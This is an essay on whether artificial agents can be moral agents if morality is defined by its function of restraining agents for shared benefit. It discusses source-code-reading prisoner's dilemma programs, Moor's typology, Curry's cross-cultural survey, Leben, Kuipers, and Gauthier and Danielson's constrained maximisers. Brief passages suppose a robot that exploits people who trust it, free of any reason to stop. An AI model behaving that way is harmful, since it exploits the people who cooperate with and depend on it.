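# Whether Artificial Agents Can Be Moral Agents If Morality Is Defined by What It Does

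## Moral agents, mixed-motive games and the senses of "functional"

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. Adult humans are the usual example, while a river is not a moral agent even when it causes damage. Philosophers disagree about whether an artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that selects its own actions in response to its situation, could ever be one. Their answers depend partly on what they take morality to be. Some hold that morality is a capacity defined by its function, which is to let agents forgo individual gains so that all can share a larger benefit. If they are right, a program that shows the right kind of restraint might be a moral agent. Critics reply that such restraint is not enough for morality, or that a machine lacks the consciousness, intentions or concern that moral action requires.

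A simple game illustrates the disagreement. Two programs play once, never meet again, and must each either cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's source code before it moves.

The simplest program that achieves cooperation here cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, so two copies of it cooperate with each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds this rule in four separate works, the earliest by McAfee in 1984. The rule is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which calls the program IsMeBot, points out that a trivial edit to one copy, such as an added comment that doesn't change what the program does, is enough to break the match. *Robust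 Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes sturdier programs that use the logic of mathematical provability to work out what the other program will do. They can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

Suppose two of the more robust programs meet and both cooperate. One view is that this is enough to make each a moral agent, since each did its part in an arrangement that left both better off. Others would object that a moral agent must understand what the cooperation is for, that the program had no real choice, or that a program isn't someone who can do right or wrong.

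### Agents, patients and Moor's four kinds

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can act morally itself. According to Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. A simple animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent. Müller adds that philosophers normally assume, as Kantian ethics does, that every agent is also a patient. The two programs give some reason to doubt this. It is hard to see what would count as wronging one of them, so if either is a moral agent, agency can probably exist without patienthood. Müller's wording also ties agency to responsibility, but other writers separate the two, so that an action could be wrong even if its agent is not to blame.

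Writers also differ in how much they require of a "moral agent." The best-known scale comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents, the lowest kind, are those whose actions have ethically significant consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So are the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are an aircraft's ground-proximity alarm and a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Moor also allows for unethical counterparts, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

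Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor gives fictional or hypothetical examples, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting, and a relief robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane. Moor says such agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will. A normal adult human is the prime example.

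The program that checks for its own copy ranks low on this scale because it only compares two strings of text. If its programmer wrote it so that both players would benefit, it is an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine. A program that works out whether another will return its cooperation is harder to place, because it processes information relevant to fairness without representing it as such. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree. But an explicit agent cannot become a full one through greater competence alone, because a full agent has features of a different sort.

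The main opposition to artificial moral agents begins at that step. On the standard view, moral agency requires mental states such as consciousness and intention, so an artificial agent without them could behave exactly as a moral agent would and still do nothing right or wrong.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken

If the function of morality is to restrain agents for their shared benefit, it is needed only in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Drivers choosing a side of the road want the same thing and need only coordinate, while chess players want opposite things and have no larger benefit to share. Danielson's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* gives overfishing and greenhouse gas emissions as examples of mixed-motive games. In both, the choice that is rational for each party leaves all of them worse off.

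The prisoner's dilemma is the most studied mixed-motive game. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects separately and offers each of them leniency for confessing. Confessing counts as defecting against the other suspect, and staying silent counts as cooperating. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, gives the game the following payoffs. Higher numbers are better, and each table cell lists the row player's payoff first.

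| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one unit in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The same holds for the column player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only their own payoffs for this argument to work. The players don't have to be selfish either, because the payoffs can represent any goals.

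When a player defects, that player gains one unit and the other loses two. Both players therefore do better if neither defects than if both do, which led the philosopher David Gauthier and others to look to the game for the nature of morality. According to Philipps, Gauthier's early example was contracts. If no court will enforce an agreement, each party does better by breaking it, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it.

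The dominance argument does not apply to the two programs because it compares two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. When programs read each other, the other program's move depends on the code it reads, and a program that would defect has different code from one that would cooperate. The real choice belongs to whoever selects the programs. A pair of programs is in program equilibrium, a term from Tennenholtz (2004), when neither side could do better by submitting a different program. Two copies of IsMeBot meet this condition because each side gets 2, and a side that submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1. One can fairly ask whether a program in that position gives anything up or whether its author was merely prudent, and the same doubt applies to the agents that Gauthier described and Danielson programmed.

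Chicken comes from the prisoner's dilemma by exchanging the two lowest payoffs, so that mutual defection is now the worst result for both.

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The name refers to two drivers who speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither does, they crash. Philipps borrows another example, in which two Dutch farmers have fields behind one dike and a storm tide is coming. The dike holds if either farmer reinforces it and breaks if neither does, and each would like the other to spend the day on it. Neither move dominates, because a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates (3 rather than 2) and by cooperating if the other defects (1 rather than 0).

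This changes what restraint means. Philipps observes that a player persuades the other with a promise in the prisoner's dilemma and with a threat in Chicken. He calls a player who is soft with the tough and tough with the soft the Bully. This policy does well in Chicken but would be irrational in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that holds back in Chicken may therefore only be yielding to a bully. With these particular payoffs, if they can be added together, the pair receives 4 unless both defect, so one player's giving way doesn't reduce their total. The remaining issue is who gets the larger share. A functional account based only on the prisoner's dilemma could easily miss this, because mutual cooperation there produces the largest total and divides it equally.

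Repetition also changes the problem, because players who will meet again can reward and punish each other. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held between computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Repeating the game does not always make cooperation rational. Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. The tenth is an ordinary single dilemma, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Real people mostly do not play this way until the last few rounds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says suggests that the argument assumes an unrealistic degree of rationality. Where no round is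 known to be the last, cooperation can be stable, but so can many other patterns of play. Danielson points out that infinitely many strategies are equilibria of the repeated game, so tit-for-tat's success shows only that it is rational to play it if enough others do.

Another question is whether cooperating for the sake of later rounds counts as moral. According to Philipps, Danielson considered such cooperation a mechanism of selfishness and wanted a test that offered no prospect of future gain. Philipps was unwilling to separate reciprocity from morality so sharply, because he considered it one of morality's biological roots. The single meeting between two programs avoids this dispute because there is no later round.

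### Four theses that share a word

A philosopher who argues that the programs are moral agents because they cooperate needs a thesis about function. There are at least four such theses, and they are about different things.

According to functionalism about the mind, a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state tends to be caused by seeing wet windows and, combined with a wish to stay dry, leads the believer to fetch an umbrella. Such a state could therefore exist in silicon as well as in neurons.

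The functional account defines morality as whatever does a certain job, here restraining action for shared benefit, without reference to minds. In the same way, anything that pumps blood round a body does the work of a heart.

Moral functionalism, which Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit put forward in 1995, is a thesis about what moral words mean. On this view, a term such as "fair" gets its meaning from its place in folk morality, the network of ordinary beliefs about which acts are fair, how fairness bears on rights and blame, and how people who think an act fair are inclined to behave. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke 2021) describes how Howard and Muntean drew on the thesis for a design in which machines acquire virtues, understood as dispositions, by learning moral patterns from data. Their design extends the thesis from the meaning of moral words to the make-up of moral agents,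 and that extension needs a separate argument.

What might be called the capacity view is directly about agents. It holds that moral agency is a set of capacities, regardless of what realises them. Stenseke takes a similar approach. His proposed agents could have a reward function that plays part of the role preferences play in people, without any experience of suffering. They could also have a kind of autonomy that still lets human operators oversee the system, intervene or share control of it.

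Each thesis can be held on its own. A philosopher might accept functionalism about the mind but think that moral truths, like those of arithmetic, hold whether or not anyone benefits from them, that people grasp them by direct insight rather than through folk morality, and that they bind only living organisms. A dualist, who thinks minds are immaterial, can accept the functional account of morality. He might say that the practice exists to secure shared benefit, but that "wrong" just means "forbidden by God" and only a soul can take part.

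Moral functionalism leaves open what folk morality contains. If its central beliefs turned out to be about purity and honour, and included the belief that only humans can sin, a follower of Jackson and Pettit would have reason to reject both the account of morality as restraint and the capacity view. She would still not have taken a position on what pains and beliefs are. Someone who holds only the capacity view could count the ability to feel guilt among the required capacities and insist that feeling is more than a causal role. She would accept a machine that felt guilt as a moral agent, but not one that merely behaved as if it did. She could also hold that morality has no function and that moral words express the speaker's attitudes.

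The case for counting the two programs as moral agents needs both the functional account of morality and a version of the capacity view that requires only the capacities needed to perform morality's function. It doesn't need functionalism about the mind, though that would help against a critic who demands beliefs and intentions. Moral functionalism may even count against the programs, because motives matter a good deal in ordinary moral thought, and it is far from obvious that a program that checks another's code has motives.

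## The case for defining morality by what it does

Philosophers who define morality by its function usually start from what goes wrong without it. In *The Object of Morality* (1971), G. J. Warnock argued that human life tends to go badly because people have limited resources, information, intelligence, rationality, and sympathy for one another. Better farming and schools can relieve scarcity and ignorance, but Warnock thought morality's main function was to counteract limited sympathy. He derived from this four dispositions that people need: to avoid harming others, to be fair, to help, and not to deceive.

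J. L. Mackie took up the idea in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). In a broad sense, he wrote, a person's morality is whatever principles finally guide his conduct. In a narrow sense, it is a system of constraints that protects other people's interests and that the agent feels as a check on his own inclinations. He gives the example of two soldiers holding neighbouring posts. If both stay, they have a fair chance of holding out until relief comes. Each is more likely to survive if he runs while the other stays, but both do worse if both run than if both stay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both soldiers would gain if something kept them both in place, whether chains or a sense of honour.

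Philip Kitcher gives a historical account of morality's function in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He argues that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in small groups but not enough to live in them peacefully. They often failed to respond to each other's needs, and the quarrels that followed took a lot of effort to settle. They remedied some of these failures of altruism by working out rules together and learning to impose them on themselves. Kitcher therefore regards ethics as a social technology that people can improve and that may take on new functions as it solves old problems.

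In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt defines moral systems more broadly, as the norms, institutions and evolved mental mechanisms that work together "to suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible".

These definitions cover slightly different things. Mackie's honourable soldier has a morality in the narrow sense because, unlike a soldier in chains, he feels a check on his inclinations. Haidt includes institutions, so a court can serve part of morality's function even if nobody's character improves. How much a machine would have to do to count as a moral agent depends a good deal on which definition is right.

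### Curry's survey of 60 societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has done the most to make the functional account testable. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurrent problems of cooperation in human life. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, so they expect several kinds of morality. Natural selection favours helping relatives, which gives rise to family duties. Coordination problems give rise to group loyalty, and the prisoner's dilemma gives rise to reciprocity. Rivals for a resource can display their strength until the weaker gives way, which is why people value bravery and deference. They can also divide the resource, which is the basis of fairness, or leave it with whoever had it first, which is the basis of property.

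Curry's account of morality covers more than restraint for shared benefit. His list includes adopting local conventions, and drivers who settle on one side of the road aren't restraining themselves. A contest in which the weaker party gives way has the structure of the game of Chicken, so what Philipps's Bully gets from the other player might count as proper respect on this account.

Curry and his colleagues predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. They tested this on ethnographies of 60 societies from six regions, a sample that the archive's compilers had chosen to limit the influence of shared history. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded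 the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant.

Of the final 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs about Chuuk record respect for property. The coders found respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, help for kin in 47, help for the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32, and fairness in only 9. Curry and colleagues attribute some of these differences to incomplete records, since they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

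The near-unanimity is partly due to the method, because the coders could count a bare mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. Before discussing their differences, the authors and the third coder agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For fairness, kappa was 0.14, mainly because the third coder had included all kinds of sharing. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, never about whether it expressed approval or condemnation, so the direction of the result is probably right.

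Two later tests gave similar results. In a 2019 questionnaire study, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa reported that people's moral values vary along the seven predicted dimensions. In *Moral Universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer to search the records of 196 more societies for words from a dictionary of moral terms, and again found most of the values in most societies. Curry co-wrote all three studies.

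The psychologist Paul Bloom raised the main difficulty in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' survey. To show that morality is cooperation, one must show both that people moralise cooperation and that they don't moralise anything else. But people seem to moralise other things too. They care about what happens to corpses, and they condemn a man who has sex with a pig without thinking him a bad cooperator. Bloom also asked what would refute the theory, given that some utilitarians deny any special duty to kin and some anarchists reject deference.

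Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, commenting on the same paper, gave cases where a moral rule seems to prevent shared benefit. A ban on selling kidneys stops a buyer and a seller from making a deal that both want. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a joint reward. That player thought it fairer to divide the reward by work done, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. People can evidently use rules about cooperation to argue for a larger share for themselves.

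Curry's group replied that the beliefs of utilitarians and anarchists are outliers, and that harm and disgust become moral matters only where cooperation is at stake. For example, people condemn battery but approve of punishment, and rules about corpses protect others from infection. The group hypothesised that much of sexual morality would also turn out to be a product or by-product of cooperation, but admitted that nobody yet understands it well. Allowing by-products is a large concession, because a rule against some harmless act that is only a by-product of mechanisms for cooperation does not itself promote cooperation, and people still call it moral.

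The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, accepts cooperation as a core function of morality but proposes that moral ideals also help a person order conflicting motives and pursue a worthwhile life, and that these ideals can require more than cooperation does. The survey is good evidence that cooperation is one function of morality. Defining morality by cooperation requires that it be the only function, or at least the essential one, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

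### Leben and Kuipers on machines

In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben uses the functional account to decide which moral theory engineers should program. He argues that moral judgement is an adaptation for getting self-interested organisms to cooperate, and he takes no position on whether nature or culture produced it. His evidence is that tit-for-tat resembles ordinary morality, which forbids harming those who have not harmed you and permits retaliation against those who have. Leben admits that this isn't conclusive, since almost any two systems look alike when described generally enough.

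Leben defines a cooperation problem as a situation in which self-interested choices lead to a result that every player would exchange for another available one. A good moral theory gets the players to that better result. He tests theories on the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and two other games. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. The "repugnant" prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs except that one player gets 1,000 for exploiting the other.

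| Game | Utilitarianism | Libertarianism | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | No reason to cooperate | Cooperate |
| Repugnant prisoner's dilemma | One player accepts exploitation | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Utilitarianism selects the outcome with the highest total payoff. That is mutual cooperation in the ordinary dilemma, with a total of 4, but exploitation in the repugnant one, with a total of 1,000. Libertarianism forbids violating rights, and a hunter who settles for a hare takes nothing that belongs to the other, so the theory gives him no reason to join the stag hunt. Maximin, which Leben takes from John Rawls, selects the outcome in which the worst-off player does best. In all three games that is mutual cooperation, which gives the worst-off player 2, while every other outcome gives the worst-off player at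 most 1. Leben applies the rule to the players as a group. A hunter who guarded only against his own worst result would go for the hare.

A utilitarian could fairly object that Leben's test requires a solution to leave every player better off, so a theory that sometimes sacrifices one player for a large total was bound to fail. Leben's description of morality's function already includes a judgement about how to share the benefits, while Curry's leaves room for deference to the strong. People who accept the functional account can therefore agree that morality promotes cooperation and still disagree about whether a particular robot is doing it well.

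In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that people learn from their society's ethics how to be trustworthy and how to recognise trustworthiness in others. People who trust one another can risk cooperating, and cooperation produces resources that the society and its members live on. In an earlier article, *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, he points out that this account reverses the usual order, in which good conduct comes first and trust merely reflects it. A robot that maximised a narrowly selfish measure of utility would exploit people who made themselves vulnerable to it, and they would soon stop cooperating. Kuipers concludes that designers must make robots that understand and follow social norms.

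To include artificial agents, he defines an agent as something that perceives its surroundings, builds an internal representation of them and acts in pursuit of goals. He excludes the nodes of a computer network that relay messages for one another, because their states and choices are too limited, so he does not call what they do cooperation. IsMeBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would probably not qualify as an agent for the same reason.

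Neither writer concludes that a robot would be a moral agent if it performed morality's function. Leben leaves open whether robots can be responsible for what they do. Kuipers says it is unclear whether a robot could ever take responsibility in the sense of caring about the consequences of failing, and that ethics may have functions besides supporting trust and cooperation. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes ten criteria for judging the moral competence of large language models, sets aside the question of moral agency. It uses "functional" to mean that a system behaves reliably, for instance by accepting correction. Such a system might be safe to deploy without having any morality of its own.

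### The argument step by step

The argument that some machines do have morality goes further than Leben or Kuipers. It runs as follows.

1. Morality is whatever restrains agents' actions for their shared benefit.
2. Different mechanisms can do this job.
3. Some artificial agents have a mechanism that does it.
4. Therefore those artificial agents have morality.

Step 1 is a conceptual claim, though its defenders understand it in different ways. Mackie was defining one sense of the word "morality". Curry treats the claim as more like the discovery that water is H2O, so evidence about what people moralise can count for or against it. Even on his view, someone has to decide whether a rule against harmless sex is a counterexample or a mistake by the people who hold it, and a survey can't settle that.

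Step 2 combines a conceptual claim and an empirical one. Nothing in the idea of restraint limits it to nerve cells, but people have to find out by trying whether a given mechanism can produce restraint in a complicated world. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends the step for artificial agents that cannot feel. It starts from two capacities that Rawls ascribed to citizens, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. A critic may say that a machine without feeling lacks real understanding and has only something similar, as sparkling wine is similar to champagne. The essay responds by asking what the real thing adds for the purposes of fair cooperation. If an agent keeps fair terms, exchanges justifications with others and helps to produce the common surplus, feeling appears to make no difference to its role in cooperation. This conclusion is about standing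 in a political community, though, and someone could accept it while denying that such an agent ever does wrong.

Step 3 is an empirical question once restraint and benefit are defined. The two programs that read each other's code reach the outcome worth 2 to each side. But Leben holds that cooperation games exist only between things that prefer some states to others, and it isn't obvious that either program prefers anything. If the scores matter only to the programmers, the programs produce a shared benefit for people and forgo nothing themselves. No experiment on the programs' moves would settle whether they have preferences.

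The conclusion follows only if "whatever" in step 1 is taken literally, and then the definition covers too much. A traffic light and the chain on Mackie's soldier both restrain people for their shared benefit, but neither has a morality. The obvious repair is to require that morality restrain an agent through its own dispositions. This excludes chains and traffic lights but keeps the soldier's sense of honour, and it may keep a program that cooperates because of how it evaluates the other player. Critics will then ask what makes a disposition an agent's own when someone else wrote it.

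Having morality isn't enough to make something a moral agent. Haidt's moral systems include institutions, and a legal code can be part of a society's morality without being able to act rightly or wrongly. To complete the argument, a functionalist must add the version of the capacity view that requires only the capacities needed to perform morality's function.

### Selected, causal and designed functions

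"Function" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an argument that switches between them is invalid. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan defined a trait's function by its history, as the past effect that explains why the trait exists now. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the thumping noise is incidental. In Leben's example, finches on a Galápagos island where seeds are the main food have strong beaks because such beaks crushed shells. Robert Cummins defined function without reference to history, as what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system. In the third sense, an artefact's function is what its maker intended it to do. A cash register is for adding up prices and holding money, even when it is doing neither.

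Suppose somebody wrote IsMeBot last night. It would have no selected function, because no earlier copies did anything that explains why it exists. But a program can acquire one if people copy the programs that avoid mutual defection and discard the rest, since the survivors then exist because of what their predecessors did. This is selection in the same sense as with the finches, although the environment is a tournament. A tournament rewards a program for its own score and not for shared benefit, but natural selection also favours whatever spreads its own genes. If that does not disqualify human conscience, it can hardly disqualify a program.

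Causal function is easier to acquire. When IsMeBot plays copies of itself, it contributes to a pattern in which everybody gets 2, starting with its first game. It always defects against programs with different code, so it contributes to no such pattern with them. Whether it performs morality's function thus depends on its opponents, which is odd if having morality is supposed to be a fact about the agent.

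The program's designed function depends on what its author wanted. The same code has a function like the one Warnock assigned to morality if its author wanted both sides to do well, but a different function if he wanted only his own side to score. Designed function also cannot define morality in general, because nobody designed human sympathy or guilt, though people devised laws and some moral rules.

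These differences matter most when an agent behaves badly. By definition, a moral agent can do wrong. In the historical sense of function, a heart that stops still has the function of pumping, so doctors can call it defective. Function by design also allows for failure, as with the idle cash register. But if having morality meant only having dispositions that currently produce shared benefit, a thoroughly selfish person or a program that cheated would be outside morality, like the weather, rather than immoral. Functionalists who want to allow for wrongdoing therefore need to appeal to a history of selection, a designer's purpose, or a capacity that the agent keeps even when it doesn't use it.

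Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that letting artificial organisms evolve is a more promising way to produce moral agents than designing them. He argues that designed agents generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, though some special kinds of design may avoid the problem. His argument concerns autonomy rather than the meaning of "function", but both considerations suggest that a program's past may matter as well as its behaviour.

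### Why it arose and why it binds

A critic can accept that morality arose because it helped people cooperate and still deny that this function defines it. Similarly, people may have evolved the ability to count because it helped them keep track of food, but arithmetic is not about food, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether believing it helps anyone eat.

Curry answers by treating the matter as an ordinary scientific identification. In *Morality as Cooperation*, his original 2016 statement of the theory, he describes the study of morality as "simply another branch of science". On this view, a theory that predicts which behaviours people will call moral is as good an account of morality as anyone could want. In his comment on the survey, Bloom points out a gap in this answer, since the demands of cooperation alone do not explain why people think of cooperating as a duty. Rats and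 dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong, and people find ice cream good without finding it obligatory.

Leben's book suggests another reply. Scientists who disagree can look for a measurement to settle the matter, but consistency can't decide between rival moral theories, because each can be consistent, even one he invents on which right actions are those that increase the number of tacos. Matching people's intuitions can't decide between them either. In his view, rights and dignity are useful fictions that people have used to tidy up their evolved judgements, so the only outside standard left is how well a theory does the job those judgements evolved to do. If so, morality differs from arithmetic, where proofs supply a standard of their own. The reply is persuasive if there are no independent moral facts, but a philosopher who thinks there are will say that it assumes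 the point in dispute.

It is harder to explain why morality binds people. In Plato's *Republic*, a man named Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and can then rob and kill without fear of punishment. If morality exists for mutual benefit, why does it bind someone who gains more without it? According to Leben, Hobbes and Gauthier both accept that Gyges has no reason to hold back. Leben agrees but insists that Gyges still does wrong. He compares morality to the Queen's Gambit in chess, which remains a strategy with definite moves even when no player cares to use it. Similarly, "You ought to free your slaves" can be true of a slave owner as a statement of what the cooperative strategy requires, whether or not he cares to follow it.

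Immanuel Kant would have said that this leaves out what is distinctive about morality. "If you want the bridge to stand, use steel" gives a reason only to people who want the bridge to stand, while "Do not enslave people" is supposed to hold whatever one wants. Leben finds such unconditional reasons unintelligible. He argues that a reason for action must be able to motivate, and that nobody can sincerely believe he ought to look after his children while not caring about them at all. But this is hard to reconcile with his treatment of Gyges, who may acknowledge what morality requires and answer that he doesn't care. Leben can escape this problem by distinguishing what morality requires from what a person sincerely thinks he ought to do, but then he has explained what makes an act wrong without explaining why its wrongness should stop anyone from doing it.

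Mackie accepted that consequence. He denied that objective values exist and thought that people make morality and give it whatever hold it has. *Eigenism* (2026), which adopts Curry's view of morality's role in an ethics meant for both humans and AI systems, gives praise and blame a large role in enforcing morality, especially where law cannot easily reach. On accounts like these, morality binds an agent in practice only if the agent cares about something that others can give or withhold. A robot that had nothing to lose by exploiting people would be in Gyges's position. It could break the rules of cooperation, and nothing in its own aims would give it a reason to stop.

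## Agents built to restrain themselves: Gauthier and Danielson

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that if others can tell what kind of agent they are dealing with, self-interest alone gives an agent a reason to become the kind that keeps its agreements. Peter Danielson then wrote such agents as computer programs and set them against one another in his book *Artificial Morality* (1992). Anyone who claims that some machines have morality must identify a mechanism that restrains them for shared benefit, and Gauthier and Danielson describe one in detail.

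### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier starts from the straightforward maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the best payoff for itself. Two such agents playing a single prisoner's dilemma both defect, even if they first promise to cooperate. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, calls this the compliance problem: it can be rational to make an agreement but irrational to keep it.

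Gauthier's solution is to have an agent choose what sort of player to be before it plays anyone. It can remain a straightforward maximiser, or it can become a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it would gain more by defecting. With everyone else it acts as a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier also requires the expected outcome to be nearly fair. He judges fairness by the proportion of its possible gain that each party gives up, and favours the agreement that makes the largest of these proportions as small as possible. In a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma that agreement is mutual cooperation, so the calculations below need no separate test of fairness.

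Suppose first that the players are transparent, meaning that they can read one another's dispositions before they act. Two constrained maximisers will then cooperate, but a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will foresee the defection and defect too. Straightforward maximisers therefore never get more than the payoff for mutual defection, while constrained maximisers get at least that much, and more when they meet each other. Whatever the rest of the population is like, becoming a constrained maximiser never leaves a player worse off.

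People are not transparent, and Gauthier calls them translucent instead. Others can do better than guess at their dispositions but cannot be certain. To find out how much translucency the argument needs, he sets the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u'' to each player and no cooperation is worth u', with u'' the larger of the two. There are three probabilities:

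- r is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population is a constrained maximiser.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one gets away with exploiting it.

A constrained maximiser can count on u' as a baseline. With probability rp it meets another of its kind and they recognise each other, which adds u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q it meets a straightforward maximiser and falls victim to it, which costs the whole of u'. Its expected payoff is therefore

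u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximiser has the same baseline. It gains 1 − u' whenever it meets a constrained maximiser and exploits it, so it expects

u' + rq(1 − u')

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fits this scheme if one divides each payoff by three, which makes u'' 2/3 and u' 1/3. If half the population are constrained maximisers and they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, the result depends on how often they are exploited.

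| Expected payoff | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 0.433 | 0.417 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 0.400 | 0.433 |

Restraint pays if straightforward maximisers succeed in one attempt in five and fails to pay if they succeed in three out of ten. Rearranging the two expressions gives Gauthier's general condition, which is that restraint is the better choice only if

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

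With these payoffs the right-hand side comes to 1 + 1/r. In an evenly divided population, constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than three times as often as they fail to recognise an exploiter. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 11. Even if nearly everyone is, it has to exceed 2. So the argument works best where restraint is already common, and it gives the first few constrained maximisers in a selfish population little reason for restraint unless they are very good at telling each other from exploiters.

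Nobody has measured p and q for human beings. Murray (1995), who is sympathetic to the project, complains in *Occurrent Contractarianism* that the values people put into such formulas look arbitrary. He reports that Gauthier answers doubts about translucency by saying that people have reputations and that their body language gives them away. Body language may well help. Reputation is a more awkward answer, because an agent that keeps its word today so that others will deal with it tomorrow is still maximising, only over a longer period, and Gauthier was supposed to be explaining restraint that doesn't depend on later rewards.

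Haji also points out that the argument works only if a player's disposition affects how others treat it. He gives a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are 10 for exploiting, 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and supposes that the two players' dispositions match 99 times in 100. A straightforward maximiser then has an expected payoff of 1.09, and a constrained one 8.91. If disposition doesn't affect treatment, the dominance argument for defecting applies again. How strong the connection is among humans is an open question, but it can be made as strong as desired between programs that read each other's code.

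Haji also questions the step from having a disposition to acting on it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out Gauthier's reasoning as two claims: it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, and once an agent has it, it is rational to act on it. But an agent might do best by acquiring the disposition, being recognised for it, and then defecting. Gauthier rules this out by holding that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Haji objects that this changes what "rational" means. Gauthier had promised to derive morality from the ordinary view that a rational agent picks the best available action, and on that view it is still better to defect at the last minute. Haji concludes that people may face situations where they must act either immorally or irrationally.

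The objection is strong against Gauthier's claim about people, but it has less force against a program, which can't reconsider at the last minute. Once someone submits the program, it runs, and if it is written to cooperate with a certain kind of opponent, it does. Gauthier himself later gave up constrained maximisation, in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), but by then his agent already existed as software.

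### Danielson's four programs

Danielson wrote his players in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The players meet once, and each can identify the other's strategy before it moves. Danielson had also considered the repeated game. Philipps cites a passage on page 47 of the book where Danielson admits to spending most of a weekend on a program that he was sure would beat tit-for-tat but that failed to do so.

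Philipps argues that a transparent game is still interesting for philosophy, though not for game theory, since the players have nothing left to guess. If I can see that my partner is going to cooperate, I can no longer excuse exploiting her as self-protection, and it is natural to call exploiting her immoral and cooperating moral.

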